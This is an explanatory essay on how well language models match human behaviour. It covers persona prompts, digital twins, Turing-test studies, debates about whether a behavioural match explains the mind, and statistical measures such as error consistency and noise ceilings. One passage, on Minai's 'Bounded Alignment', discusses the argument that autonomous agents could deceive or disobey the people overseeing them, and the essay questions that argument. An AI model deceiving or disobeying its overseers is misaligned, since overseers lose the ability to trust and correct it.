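Many researchers try to make a model behave like a certain person by including a persona, a description of that person, in the prompt. Binz and colleagues tested this with Psych-201 by placing a short interview before each transcript. The interview gave the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results where available. It made almost no difference to how well the models predicted that participant, with effects ranging from d = −0.02 to d = 0.02. The effects stayed small even in experiments on child development, where age is known to matter.

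The transcripts already contained the participant's earlier choices, which may be more informative than a person's age. Persona descriptions may therefore still be useful when nothing else is known about someone, but the result is evidence against the assumption that a persona turns a general model into a copy of an individual.

Richer data about a person can help a model predict that person's answers. In a 2024 study of 1,052 Americans, Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a language model the transcript of a two-hour interview with each person. The resulting simulations, often called digital twins, answered questions from a large social survey. They matched the participants' answers 85 per cent as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. For instance, if a person repeated 80 of 100 answers, a twin at that level would match 68.

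That figure can make digital twins look better than they are, because many people give the same answer to a survey question. If 68 per cent of a population says yes, a twin that always says yes is right 68 per cent of the time but tells us nothing about how individuals differ. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues compared digital twins with the people they were modelled on in 19 studies. They used correlation, which measures whether the twins differ from one another in the same way as the people do. The average correlation was only about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the twins' answers varied less than the people's.

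Simulated survey respondents should, as a group, give each answer about as often as a real group would, but they don't have to match particular people. Post-training seems to cause problems here too. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work in which post-training narrowed the range of opinions towards those of certain groups. They also cite a 2025 study in which post-trained models predicted public opinion far worse than base models when neither had been trained specifically for the task.

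### Passing for a person in conversation

Turing's test requires an even looser match, since a program only has to convince a judge. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego had judges exchange messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then decide which was the person. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when the researchers told it to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, but only 36 per cent of the time without that persona.

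A persona that does not help predict an individual's behaviour can therefore greatly affect whether a model passes for a person, as van Rooij and colleagues would expect of a decoy in a loose test. The 73 per cent figure also suggests that the imitation was imperfect. If the program's messages had been indistinguishable from a person's, judges could only have guessed, and would have picked it about half the time. They noticed some difference between the program and the real people, and took it as a sign that the program was human.

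## Whether a behavioural match explains the mind

Psychologists could have a program that passes every test of human-like behaviour and still not know how people think. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to copy human behaviour, but van Rooij and colleagues wrote their 2024 paper for cognitive scientists. They doubt that building a human-like program would explain the mind, even if engineers could do it.

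### Makeism and decoys

Van Rooij and colleagues coined the word "makeism" for an attitude that they trace back to the early years of AI. Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij, in *Modern Alchemy*, divide it into three claims:

- Engineers can build human cognition in a computer.
- Building it is enough to explain it.
- Building it is necessary to explain it.

All makeists accept the second claim, and some also accept the third. Guest and colleagues quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote in 1995 that researchers can "prove, through building" that they have worked out the human mechanism. Marcin Miłkowski went further in 2013, writing that replicating a mechanism in a different medium is the only way to make sure we understand it.

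The Ingenia Theorem is relevant only to the first claim. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from the theorem that this claim is false, but their proof covers arbitrary distributions, not human behaviour in particular, so the claim may still be true.

The arguments against the other two claims don't depend on the theorem. Block's machine would talk exactly like Aunt Bertha, but nobody would learn how she thinks from it, so building a copy is not enough to explain her mind. Explanation doesn't always require building, either, since physicists explained the tides by the moon's gravity without making a moon. If the theorem did hold for people, the third claim would imply that nobody could ever explain the mind.

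Guest and colleagues compare makeists with the Europeans who spent centuries trying to reproduce Chinese porcelain. In 1794 Josiah Spode produced bone china in England, using ash from cattle bones. It was white and translucent, but no one could learn from its recipe how potters in the Chinese city of Jingdezhen made the original.

Building a program can still help a theorist. In 1977 the computer scientist Wendy Lehnert asked what experiment could possibly show how people answer a question like "What's your name?" She recommended writing a program that answers questions, because its failures reveal where the theory behind it is weak. Van Rooij and colleagues agree that such failures are informative, but deny that a program's success would show how people answer questions. A program that learns from data is less useful for testing a theory than one like Lehnert's, because its makers may not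 know what theory, if any, it embodies.

Van Rooij and colleagues predict that every AI system of the next few decades will be a decoy, a system that looks human-like but does not approximate human cognition. That prediction depends on the theorem, whereas calling a particular system a decoy requires evidence about that system, such as Centaur's superhuman memory for digits. It is unclear whether "decoy" also covers a system that passes even strict tests of behaviour but works quite differently inside.

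### Same output, different steps

Van Rooij and colleagues use sorting to explain why behaviour alone does not reveal how a system works. Bubble sort goes through a list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Insertion sort takes one item at a time and moves it to its place among the items already sorted. Both turn 4, 2, 5, 1, 3 into 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and they give the same result for every other list. An observer who sees only the sorted lists cannot tell which method a person uses.

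Philosophers of science use the term underdetermination for cases where the same data fit more than one theory. Even what a person can do is underdetermined, because any finite set of observations fits infinitely many functions. For example, someone who has correctly sorted a thousand lists of ten cards might do something else when given eleven cards.

Timing can help show which sorting method a person is using. Suppose ten cards are in order except that the lowest card is at the end. Insertion sort needs 17 comparisons to sort them. Bubble sort needs 45, even in a version that skips cards already in their final place and stops after a pass without swaps. With twenty cards, the figures are 37 and 190. If a person takes about twice as long with twenty cards as with ten, insertion sort is the better guess, because bubble sort would take about four times as long. This test only works if the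 two methods need different numbers of comparisons for the cards used. If the only misplaced card is the highest one, at the front, both methods need 17 comparisons for ten cards.

Errors can also show which method someone used. Someone who sorts 4, 2, 5, 1, 3 with bubble sort and runs out of time after the first pass will be left with 2, 4, 1, 3, 5. Insertion sort never produces that order from the same starting list.

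Timing evidence rules out some algorithms without showing which of the rest is being used. There are many other ways to sort a list, and a program could run insertion sort with added pauses to imitate the timing of bubble sort. The argument from timing also depends on each comparison taking about equally long, which may not be true of a tired person.

### From a match to a mechanism

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, found that neuroscientists often infer from a behavioural or neural match that a model works as people do. They reconstruct the argument as follows: if a model's output correlates with human behaviour or brain activity, the model works as people do; this model's output correlates; therefore it works as people do. The argument is valid, but its first premise is false, because systems that work differently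 can produce the same output, as a clockwork clock and a digital clock do when they show the same time. Researchers can reasonably believe the converse, that a model which works as people do will also match human data. But inferring from the match that the model works as people do is then a fallacy, known as affirming the consequent.

Guest and Martin also point out that researchers apply the false premise inconsistently, because they count a model's successes in its favour but do not count its failures against it. For example, tiny changes to a photograph of a panda, invisible to people, can make a neural network label it a gibbon. Anyone who believed that a match implies the same workings would have to conclude from this failure that the network never matched people, but researchers usually conclude that it needs some adjustment.

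The charge of fallacy is too strong if it means that a match is no evidence. Scientists routinely infer the best available explanation from its consequences, and Guest and Martin acknowledge that this inference has the same logical form. The strength of the evidence depends on what share of wrong models would also match. Suppose a researcher gives a model a 1 per cent chance of working as people do, and any model that works that way is certain to match. If one in five of the models that work differently would also match, a successful test raises the chance to only about 5 per cent. If one in a thousand would, the chance rises to about 91 per cent.

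### Scoring Centaur's plausibility

In April 2026 Da Pelo and colleagues tried to measure how far Centaur's workings differ from a person's. They scored it on the spaceship task, where people hunt for treasure. According to the standard theory of this task, people do four things:

- adjust their estimate of each option after every reward
- plan by using the probability that a spaceship will reach each planet
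- keep their first choice in mind until the reward arrives
- hold only three or four items in memory at once

Da Pelo and colleagues scored Centaur's structure at 0.17 out of 1, giving it credit only for keeping information in mind. It scored 0.37 for the range of abilities it covers and 0.96 for matching human performance. Structure counted for half of the total and the other two scores for a quarter each, so its overall plausibility was 0.42. Changing the weights by up to 30 per cent gave overall scores between 0.32 and 0.51.

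The contrast between 0.96 and 0.17 is more informative than the total, which depends on some debatable choices. For example, half of the score for range is for sensing and moving, which a text model cannot do and the task hardly requires. More seriously, the structural score measures agreement with a theory of human learning that is underdetermined. Centaur also gets no credit for learning from rewards, because its parameters stay fixed while it plays. Yet its choices do respond to the rewards recorded in the transcript, and whether that counts as the same mechanism depends on how abstractly one describes the mechanism.

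The performance score leaves out timing. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's uncertainty predicts people's reaction times, but Da Pelo and colleagues argue that this adds no independent evidence. People take longer over more uncertain choices, so any model that matches their choice probabilities will also predict some of their timing. Centaur's own running time depends on the hardware.

Da Pelo and colleagues' comparison of Centaur with other language models is weak because they gave the other models a file listing which choices would bring treasure in each round. When they removed the current round's rewards from the file, the average scores of the two models they retested worsened to 0.67 and 0.69, about the same as guessing.

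Their test with brain data better illustrates how easily wrong models can produce a match. They showed language models an example of activity across 14 brain regions and asked them to predict the activity at each choice. The best model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.93 with the human measurements, although the predicted amounts were often far off. A model could achieve much of this correlation by repeating the overall pattern in the example.

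### Computation without building minds

In their 2026 article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, van Rooij and Guest warn psychologists against treating AI systems as minds or as theories, and against trying to automate cognitive science.

Psychologists who treat AI systems as minds may use them in place of human participants. The poor results of digital twins are a better reason for caution than van Rooij and Guest's objection that the Ingenia Theorem rules out an adequate substitute.

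The warning about theories does not depend on the theorem. In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, Guest compares predictive models with tide tables, which people used to forecast high and low tides long before anyone knew what caused them. The comparison is fair, but it also shows that predictions can help test theories, since any theory of the tides has to agree with the tables.

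Van Rooij and Guest argue against automation by citing Rich and colleagues' proof that finding explanations is intractable, but that proof has the same gap as the Ingenia Theorem. Guest also gives practical reasons that would apply even if automation were feasible, such as the risks that researchers will get stuck in existing theories and that future scientists will lose skills.

Van Rooij and Guest still want psychologists to use computer science, but to test theories. Consider a theory in which people decide what to believe by finding the most consistent combination of all their beliefs. If a person can accept or reject each of fifty beliefs, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations. Checking them all at a thousand per second would take more than 35,000 years. Unless there is a much faster method, the theory cannot be right as it stands, because people make up their minds in seconds.

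The theorist can then look for a small change that makes the theory feasible. If the beliefs form a chain and each bears only on its neighbours, there are 49 links with four combinations each, and a simple method can find the best overall combination by checking just 196 pairs. The revised theory also makes the new prediction that people will struggle when many beliefs bear on one another at once. Experimenters can test this without building an artificial mind.

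This is a sensible way to improve a theory, and it does not depend on the Ingenia Theorem. It also suggests improving the theorem by working out which restrictions on D make learning tractable and whether human behaviour satisfies them.

### Prediction as a constraint on theories

In *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, Carvalho and Lampinen (2025) see a larger role for models that perform tasks. They argue that a theory that fits one simple experiment is barely constrained, and requiring the same model to predict behaviour in many realistic settings rules out more of its rivals. Van Rooij and Guest also complain that a model of a laboratory task is not yet a theory of a capacity such as reasoning.

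Carvalho and Lampinen give the example of someone who often walks to a music school, notices a jazz café just off the route, and later wants to go there. One theory is that people store in advance where each route leads, which makes them fast but does not help them reach a new goal near an old route. Another is that they plan each trip when they need it, so they can find the café but have to think for longer. Earlier experiments used artificial worlds with around 13 locations, where planning takes so little effort that it is hard to distinguish from remembering.

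In larger worlds, people both found nearby goals and reacted quickly, which neither theory predicts. Carvalho and other colleagues therefore proposed that people mentally rehearse possible detours and store the results for later. Their model also predicted behaviour in an even more realistic world with many objects. As with the sorted cards, researchers could tell apart theories that had looked alike by using the right test and recording people's timing.

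Realistic settings can also change what people do. In a study that Carvalho and Lampinen cite, 10 per cent of participants who read about a moral dilemma said they would push one person off a bridge to save five others, but 65 per cent chose to push in virtual reality. A model that matched the written answers perfectly would have badly mispredicted the choices people made in virtual reality.

A compact model that predicts human behaviour well across many tasks must, unlike Block's machine, have captured some pattern in that behaviour. But different mechanisms can produce the same pattern, so accurate predictions across many settings do not establish which mechanism people use.

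Carvalho and Lampinen therefore ask for a theory that combines a model that performs the same tasks as people with a simpler account of why that model behaves as it does. They cite a 2021 study in which Joshua Peterson and colleagues trained a neural network purely to predict people's choices between gambles. The team then used the network to develop a simpler model that a psychologist could understand. This model predicted choices about equally well by shifting between older theories of choice according to the context.

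Carvalho and Lampinen want models that start from a theory, unlike Centaur, which is trained to reproduce experimental data. They regard models like Centaur mainly as possible tools for designing experiments.

### What would count as evidence

Guest and Martin would accept a match as support for a model if researchers first said which mechanism the model shares with people and then collected data that could prove them wrong. Da Pelo and colleagues would also look for human-like errors and timing, and for human limits such as a small working memory. Carvalho and Lampinen would look mainly for successful predictions on new tasks, together with an explanation that researchers can test by altering the model's internal workings.

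These demands are compatible, and the study of detours largely meets them. It proposed a specific mechanism that people's reaction times could have refuted. Centaur's scores would not be enough for either side, because they do not explain why the model predicts what it does.

The remaining disagreement is about how to find good theories. Van Rooij and Guest want scientists to develop theories slowly through their own thinking, and they expect models trained on human data to mislead. Carvalho and Lampinen think researchers can also build a complex model first and then work out why it succeeds. Peterson's study is one case where this worked, but it concerned choices between gambles, which are far simpler than most human behaviour.

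## Behavioural alignment as a limited match

A model that matches human behaviour in some respects can be useful even if it explains nothing and covers only a small part of life. For example, a town council could use a model to predict how residents will answer a housing survey, even if the model can do nothing else. The council would still need to know how closely the model's answers resemble the residents' answers, and in what respects.

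### The terms of a match

Behavioural alignment is a measured match between what people do and what a model does. "The model behaves like people" is an incomplete claim, much as "the station is close" is incomplete until someone says what it is close to. If the council claims that its model answers like the town's residents, nobody can test the claim until the council has settled:

- which situations it covers, such as twenty written questions about housing
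- which people it covers, such as adults who live in the town this year
- whether the model should match each resident or only the residents as a group
- how to measure the match
- how large an error is acceptable
- what the council will use the answers for

Changing any of these can turn a true claim into a false one. A model may come within five percentage points for the whole town but be off by thirty points for tenants. A five-point error hardly matters if the council is choosing questions for a real survey, but it makes the model useless for forecasting a close referendum.

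Van Rooij and colleagues' condition for success is also a set of such terms. It covers every situation in D and requires only a tiny margin over chance. It doesn't specify how rare a behaviour can be and still count as human.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, defined behavioural alignment differently, as similarity in the factors that influence behaviour and in how behaviour changes over time. One of their tests compared the Trust Game with the Dictator Game. In the Trust Game, a player receives $10 and may send some of it to a second player. The amount sent is tripled, and the second player may return part of it. In the Dictator Game, the second player cannot return anything. In an earlier study, people sent an average of $6.00 in the Trust Game and $3.60 in the Dictator Game, so the hope of getting something back raised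 the amount they sent by $2.40. GPT-4, playing a range of invented characters, sent $6.90 and $6.30, a difference of $0.60.

Xie and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 anticipates reciprocity as people do. Its effect is in the same direction as the human effect but, at 60 cents, is a quarter of the size. Their definition of behavioural alignment doesn't specify how large a difference is acceptable, so it is unclear whether this counts as a match.

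Looking at factors is still useful because a model that sent $6.00 in both games would exactly match the human average in the Trust Game but would poorly predict what people do when the rules change. Xie and colleagues also had the models write out their beliefs, desires and intentions before each decision, and they count this reasoning as part of behaviour. This makes the test stricter, although the written reasoning is also output and may not reveal how the model reached its decision.

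### Representations and values

A match in behaviour is different from a match in internal workings. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) uses "representational alignment" for the extent to which the internal representations of two systems agree. Researchers often measure it by checking whether both systems treat the same things as similar, such as whether both place a cat nearer to a dog than to a lorry. They can read a network's internal activity directly, but they usually have to infer people's representations from answers or brain scans.

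Improving one kind of match does not always improve the other. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite research in which models that were better at recognising objects often agreed less with human judgements of similarity. They also cite a study in which models learned new tasks from a few examples. Models did well when their representations were either very close to people's or very far from them, and did worst in between.

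Value alignment is different again, because it means that a system acts in ways people want or approve of. Many drivers, for instance, exceed the speed limit. A simulated driver in a traffic model should speed about as often as real drivers do, or planners will get the wrong journey times. A driverless car that copied this habit would match human behaviour equally well, but its passengers and pedestrians might reasonably object.

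### Matching individuals and matching groups

The simplest measure of a match is accuracy, the share of cases in which the model gives the same answer as the person. It can be misleading when people's answers vary. In the office where 70 per cent of people answer "fine", 20 per cent answer "tired" and 10 per cent complain about the train, a model that always says "fine" is right 70 per cent of the time. A model that draws its answers at random with exactly the human probabilities is right only

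0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54,

or 54 per cent of the time. Accuracy therefore ranks the monotonous model above the one that reproduces the office perfectly.

Binz and colleagues scored Centaur on the likelihood it gave to people's choices, a measure that does not have this flaw. The score is logarithmic, and lower is better. A model gets the best possible average by stating the true human probabilities, which in the office example gives 0.80. A model that gives "fine" 90 per cent and the other two answers 5 per cent each scores 0.97. One that is certain of "fine" gets an infinitely bad score if anybody gives another answer. But the measure requires the model's probabilities, and users of commercial models often see only the answers.

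For groups, researchers can compare the share of people who give each answer with the share of model outputs that do. Total variation distance measures how much of the distribution is in the wrong place, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far that part would have to move. Suppose a model's distribution on a five-point scale otherwise matches people's, but 10 per cent of answers that should be "agree" are "strongly agree". Both distances are 0.1. If those answers are "strongly disagree" instead, total variation distance is still 0.1, but Wasserstein distance is 0.3 because they are three steps from "agree".

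A model can match a group without matching anyone in it. If Anna supports a new tram line and Ben opposes it, a model that swaps their answers still reproduces the group's even split, even though it gets both people's answers wrong.

Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations …*, found a conflict of this kind in real survey data. They gave three language models the age, sex, education, income, religion and party identification of 340 Americans and had them predict each person's answers to two questions about vaccines. When the prompts were written in the style of a formal survey record, Claude Sonnet 4.6's predictions agreed better with individuals' answers about how far they trusted federal oversight of vaccine safety, but its overall distribution of answers to that question became less accurate. The agreement score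 also overstated the improvement for individuals, because it can rise when predictions become more spread out, and the model's average squared error had gone up slightly.

With the original prompt, the models' predictions were wrong in opposite directions. Claude predicted that 34 per cent of respondents would disagree that vaccines are safe, but only 4 per cent did. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that nobody would disagree or be neutral, although 26 per cent chose the neutral answer. A council that switched from one model to the other could therefore get very different results for the same residents.

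Agreement with the human average can also hide a failure to match individual people. Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2024), in *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, compared people's and models' ratings of how closely 67 words are related, which requires 2,211 ratings to cover every pair. Of the models tested, GPT-4o came closest to the human average. But no model agreed more than moderately with any individual person, and none reproduced the differences between people.

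### How far people agree with one another

Two random samples of people will differ, so a model's distance from a group is hard to interpret without a comparison. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) provides one for an experiment on affordable housing. Across 18 groups defined by party, by whether people owned or rented, and by whether the housing would be near or far away, the average total variation distance was 0.561 between the language model Qwen and people, and 0.098 between two matched samples of people. So sampling error could explain only a small part of the model's distance.

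When people disagree, even an ideal model cannot agree with all of them. The noise ceiling is the best score such a model could reach. For example, each model in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) made one set of predictions for everyone who saw the same faces, although the participants gave different answers.

Researchers usually estimate a lower and an upper bound for the ceiling by using the participants' combined answers in place of the ideal model. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses the majority vote of ten people. If the vote includes the person whose answer is being predicted, the estimate is too high because that person's own answer contributes to the prediction. Leaving the person out makes the estimate too low because the vote then includes fewer people.

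Suppose ten people split nine to one on half of the items and five to five on the rest. The full vote is right 90 per cent of the time on the first half and 50 per cent on the second, which gives an upper bound of 70 per cent. If each person's answer is instead predicted from the other nine votes, accuracy on the first half stays at 90 per cent. On an evenly split item, the other nine always vote five to four against that person's answer, so the vote is always wrong. This gives a lower bound of 45 per cent. A model that scores 60 per cent may be close to perfect or have some way to go, and only more participants could narrow the range.

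The ceiling also depends on how many people researchers ask. If a single rating has reliability r, which is roughly the correlation between two people's ratings of the same things, then the average of k ratings has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

and the highest correlation that a model can reach with this average is the square root of that number. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe streets looked in photographs. They disagreed so much that r was only 0.138. With an average of 7.4 ratings per photograph, the ceiling was about 0.74. The model's correlation of 0.26 was thus about 35 per cent of what was achievable. With 100 ratings per photograph, the ceiling would rise to 0.97, but for predicting a single person's rating it would be just 0.37.

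Such a ceiling applies only to the population that supplied the ratings, and only to models that make the same prediction for everyone. If Anna's earlier ratings show that she dislikes underpasses, a model with access to them could predict her next rating better than the majority of her neighbours would.

### Error consistency

In tasks with right answers, a model and a person can be equally accurate but get different items wrong. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced a measure called error consistency to detect this. It compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong on the same item with how often this would happen by chance.

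Suppose a person names 80 out of 100 blurred pictures correctly and a model names 70. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 per cent of the pictures and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 per cent. They would therefore agree 62 per cent of the time by chance. Suppose they actually agree on 74 pictures. The measure, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that would be possible beyond chance:

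κ = (0.74 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.32.

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. In this example, both are right on 62 pictures and both are wrong on 12, twice as many as chance would produce.

Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to sixteen image-recognition networks and found patterns that accuracy scores alone would not have shown. The networks' errors were more consistent with one another than people's errors were. Consistency between networks and people was close to zero for line drawings and for pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

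Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) warn in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that kappa cannot be high when two observers' accuracies differ a lot. If their accuracies are 80 and 70 per cent, they must disagree on at least 10 per cent of the pictures, which limits kappa to about 0.74. If the model were right every time, kappa would be zero however well the person did, because the two could not share any mistakes.

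Klein and colleagues also give kappa a more intuitive meaning by considering a model that copies the person's result, right or wrong, on some share of the pictures and is right or wrong independently on the rest. If the model and the person are equally accurate, kappa is exactly the share copied. They derive a correction for unequal accuracies, which gives a share of 37.5 per cent in the example.

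Estimates of kappa from small experiments are very uncertain. Klein and colleagues found that even with 400 pictures, the range of plausible values spans about 0.2. When they re-examined well-known comparisons, the gap between people and machines remained, but many of the reported differences between vision models could have been due to chance.

Error consistency also does not distinguish between different mistakes. A person who mistakes a cat for a dog and a model that mistakes it for a lorry count as agreeing. The measure also does not apply to questions with no right answer, such as "How are you?"

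Researchers also cannot assume that a test's official answers are the ones people give. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people items from nine common AI tests, on topics such as irony, morality and what other people believe. People agreed with the official answers only 69.7 per cent of the time on average. On one test, which asks whether a remark is supportive, they agreed 45 per cent of the time, less often than a coin toss would. A model with a perfect score on these tests would differ from people on nearly a third of the answers on average.

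### Restricting the domain

Limiting the match to a narrow domain is not enough to avoid the intractability argument, although van Rooij and Guest make an exception for well-circumscribed tasks. Bob does only one thing, which is to answer Alice's challenges with a secret key, but no fast method can learn to copy him by observation if one-way functions exist. The engineer also needs to know that the behaviour has a structure that some fast method can learn.

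If people accept a proposal whenever a weighted sum of its features passes a threshold, linear programming takes polynomial time to find weights that fit a set of examples. The number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the number of features. This does not contradict the Ingenia Theorem, because the learner only has to succeed on distributions of one simple form.

Real answers are noisier than this. If no set of weights fits all the examples, finding the one with the fewest errors is NP-hard in general. But a logit model, which turns the weighted sum into a probability for each answer, remains easy to fit. Huang and Lee used such a model as a benchmark for the language models, with the same six facts about each person. Its agreement with the real respondents was 0.34 for one question and 0.48 for the other, measured by a form of kappa that penalises large errors more than small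 ones. That was better than the language models in four of six comparisons and statistically indistinguishable from them in the other two. The match is still modest, which shows that a model can be inaccurate even when the domain is restricted enough to make learning feasible.

Guerzhoy gives further examples of structure that lets engineers rule out many distributions in advance. A model of human chess moves has to follow the rules of chess, and photographs of the natural world have regular patterns at several scales.

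Van Rooij and colleagues agree that chess is a special case, with its fixed board, limited number of pieces and small set of rules. They think language, reasoning and perception can't be confined to a fixed problem space in this way because these capacities are domain-general.

Syllogisms, a classic reasoning task, are a good test of this claim. Two premises, such as "All A are B" and "Some B are C", may or may not imply a conclusion about A and C. Each premise has one of four forms, and the terms can appear in four arrangements, which makes 64 pairs of premises. Each pair has nine possible responses, including "nothing follows", so a table of 576 probabilities describes all of this behaviour. If 1,000 people responded to each pair, researchers would know each probability to within about three percentage points. A program could then reproduce how people as a group reason about these problems,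 mistakes included.

However, the table works only as long as the terms are letters. Many people accept the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" because they know that the conclusion is true. The argument is invalid, since the same reasoning would prove that cows are flowers. Once the premises are about real things, people's beliefs about the world affect their answers, and 64 rows are no longer enough. This supports van Rooij and colleagues' view of reasoning as a whole, but it does not rule out matching reasoning within stated limits. Researchers could try to widen those limits, for example by asking other people how believable each conclusion is, adding these ratings to the model and checking whether its predictions hold for new topics.

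Conversation is harder to restrict, because the other speaker can change the subject. A program may order food just as people do until the waiter mentions that his daughter is getting married. Waiters may still make such remarks even if the program's makers exclude them from a test. A claim about restaurant conversations therefore has to cover whatever people say there, or be explicitly limited to part of the conversation.

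Human behaviour could be both domain-general and learnable if people rely on a limited stock of procedures. Guerzhoy points out that nobody has shown that people carry out arbitrary algorithms, and that they may use only known procedures and close variants of them. If code for all of these existed and the training data included it, learning to copy people would very likely be tractable. He adds that no such code exists for human behaviour in general and that nobody has shown it could be written.

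### Where a match is useful

Ying and colleagues give two practical reasons for wanting human-like systems. People are good at guessing what others will do, so a system that behaves like a person is easier to work with. For example, someone carrying a table downstairs with a robot would like it to pause at the corner, as a human partner would. Researchers could also use simulated people to test a questionnaire or a product before paying real participants.

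Matching human behaviour is also the natural standard for questions without a correct answer, such as whether a joke is funny. But Ying and colleagues warn that reproducing human errors may be counterproductive in tasks such as proving theorems or predicting protein shapes.

Replacing human participants altogether is more controversial. A 2025 article, *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants*, argues that people who propose it make one or more of these mistakes:

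- equating the prediction of text with human intelligence
- treating a model as the average human
- taking a match for an explanation
- attributing human qualities to AI systems
- treating an identity as if it fixed what a person thinks
- using a model's output in place of evidence from people

Some of these errors are mistakes about what a model is, and they do not undermine a carefully stated claim of a match. The council's forecast may be accurate whether or not anyone thinks the model is intelligent. The errors about averages and identities are more serious because they affect the forecast itself. In Huang and Lee's study, all three models predicted Republicans' views on vaccine safety less accurately than Democrats' views. On the five-point scale, Claude's average error was 1.62 points for Republicans and 0.60 for Democrats. Claude also greatly overestimated how many people thought vaccines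 unsafe. A model that relies too heavily on a stereotype of Republican opinion would be expected to make such errors.

The article accepts language models as simulation tools, provided that researchers check the output against human data. Researchers still have to survey people, but they can survey a small sample, use it to correct the model's errors and apply the corrected model to everyone else. How much this helps depends on the correlation ρ between the model's predictions and people's answers. Even if the simulation is free and covers the whole population, a correction of this kind reduces the variance of the estimated average by at most a fraction ρ².

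Peng, Toubia and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.2 for digital twins. At that level, the variance falls by 4 per cent, so a survey of 1,000 people becomes as precise as one of about 1,042. With a correlation of 0.8, it would be as precise as a survey of nearly 2,800. A weak match is almost useless here, even if statistically significant, whereas a strong one could save a lot of money. The check also has to cover the questions researchers want to ask, since a model that predicts views on housing well may predict views on vaccines badly.

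### Where copying people is a mistake

Some researchers think that developers should be wary of using observed behaviour as a target at all. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, describe alignment as changing a model's parameters θ with an eye to the distance

‖f(θ) − g(ω)‖,

where ω is the target and the functions f and g make the model and the target comparable. They call alignment empirical if the target is observed human behaviour and prescriptive if it consists of principles laid down in advance. They also separate alignment before a system's release from alignment during or after its use. Their objection is only to empirical alignment before release, because the biases in the data then become part of the model and are hard to remove.

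Many of these biases do not shrink as the data grow. Suppose half of a town supports a new road, but supporters are twice as likely to answer the survey. Two thirds of the answers will favour the road, whether there are a thousand or ten million. People who answer may also tend to agree with whatever the question suggests or pick the first option on the list. Rodemann and colleagues add that people are better at stating rational principles than at following them. For example, most would accept that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa should prefer tea to cocoa, but their own choices sometimes violate this rule.

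They also worry that a system trained to match people will miss whatever people fail to notice, which would make it less useful for scientific discovery. They compare this with a principle from cosmology, that we can observe only a universe in which observers are possible. The comparison is loose, because a system trained on human data can also learn from telescopes and experiments. Still, if a system's only goal were to copy people, improving on them would not serve that goal.

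The argument about sampling applies to every use of human data, including simulation. The argument about irrationality applies only when a system is supposed to act well, because a simulated shopper should make the same inconsistent choices as real shoppers. Written principles do not entirely remove the difficulty either, since somebody has to choose them, and asking the public which ones it prefers brings back the same survey biases.

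Rodemann and colleagues count training on people's ratings of a model's answers as empirical alignment, because rating is also a human behaviour. But such training teaches a model to produce what raters approve of, and the comparisons of base and post-trained models showed that this can make the model less like people. "Observed behaviour" can thus mean what people do themselves or what they reward in others, and a system that matches one may not match the other.

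Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, proposes a looser goal for future general-purpose agents. Almost everyone who deals with them or is affected by them should find their behaviour acceptable almost always, though not necessarily ideal. The name comes from bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and knowledge settle for decisions that are good enough. Minai argues that a useful agent needs autonomy, creativity and the ability to keep learning, and that these same qualities would allow it to deceive or disobey. He therefore thinks we should expect no better conduct from it than from well-behaved people and trained animals.

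This standard is a form of value alignment that allows some deviation, since it concerns what people accept. An agent could meet it while behaving very differently from a human, and a perfect copy of an aggressive driver would fail it. Minai's argument gives good reason to doubt that anyone can guarantee perfect conduct, but an agent's ability to deceive doesn't determine how often it will.

The comparison with people is also a poor way to choose the tolerance. If one decision in a thousand is unacceptable, a person who makes a hundred decisions a day will make an unacceptable one about every ten days, while a system that makes a million a day will make a thousand unacceptable ones daily. People also tend to make different mistakes, so they can often correct each other, whereas many copies of one system may all make the same mistake at once.

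### Advice that people would give

*Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry, 2026) describes a Google study that compared the advice of 25 language models with people's preferences. The researchers turned statements from personality questionnaires into everyday situations with two possible courses of action, for example acting on impulse or checking the details first. Each model gave advice in its own words, and another language model decided which course it had recommended. For every situation, ten people from a pool of 550 said which course they preferred. The full paper, published under the same title in 2026, reports that there were 2,300 situations.

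When all ten people agreed, the largest models almost always agreed with them. When the majority was smaller but still clear, these models matched it only a little over 80 per cent of the time, and many small models did hardly better than chance. Models tended to recommend openness about feelings at work where people preferred composure, and keeping the peace in arguments where people would have stood their ground. They also sometimes recommended acting at once on an offer that people would have checked first, although the same models rated themselves low in impulsiveness on the questionnaires.

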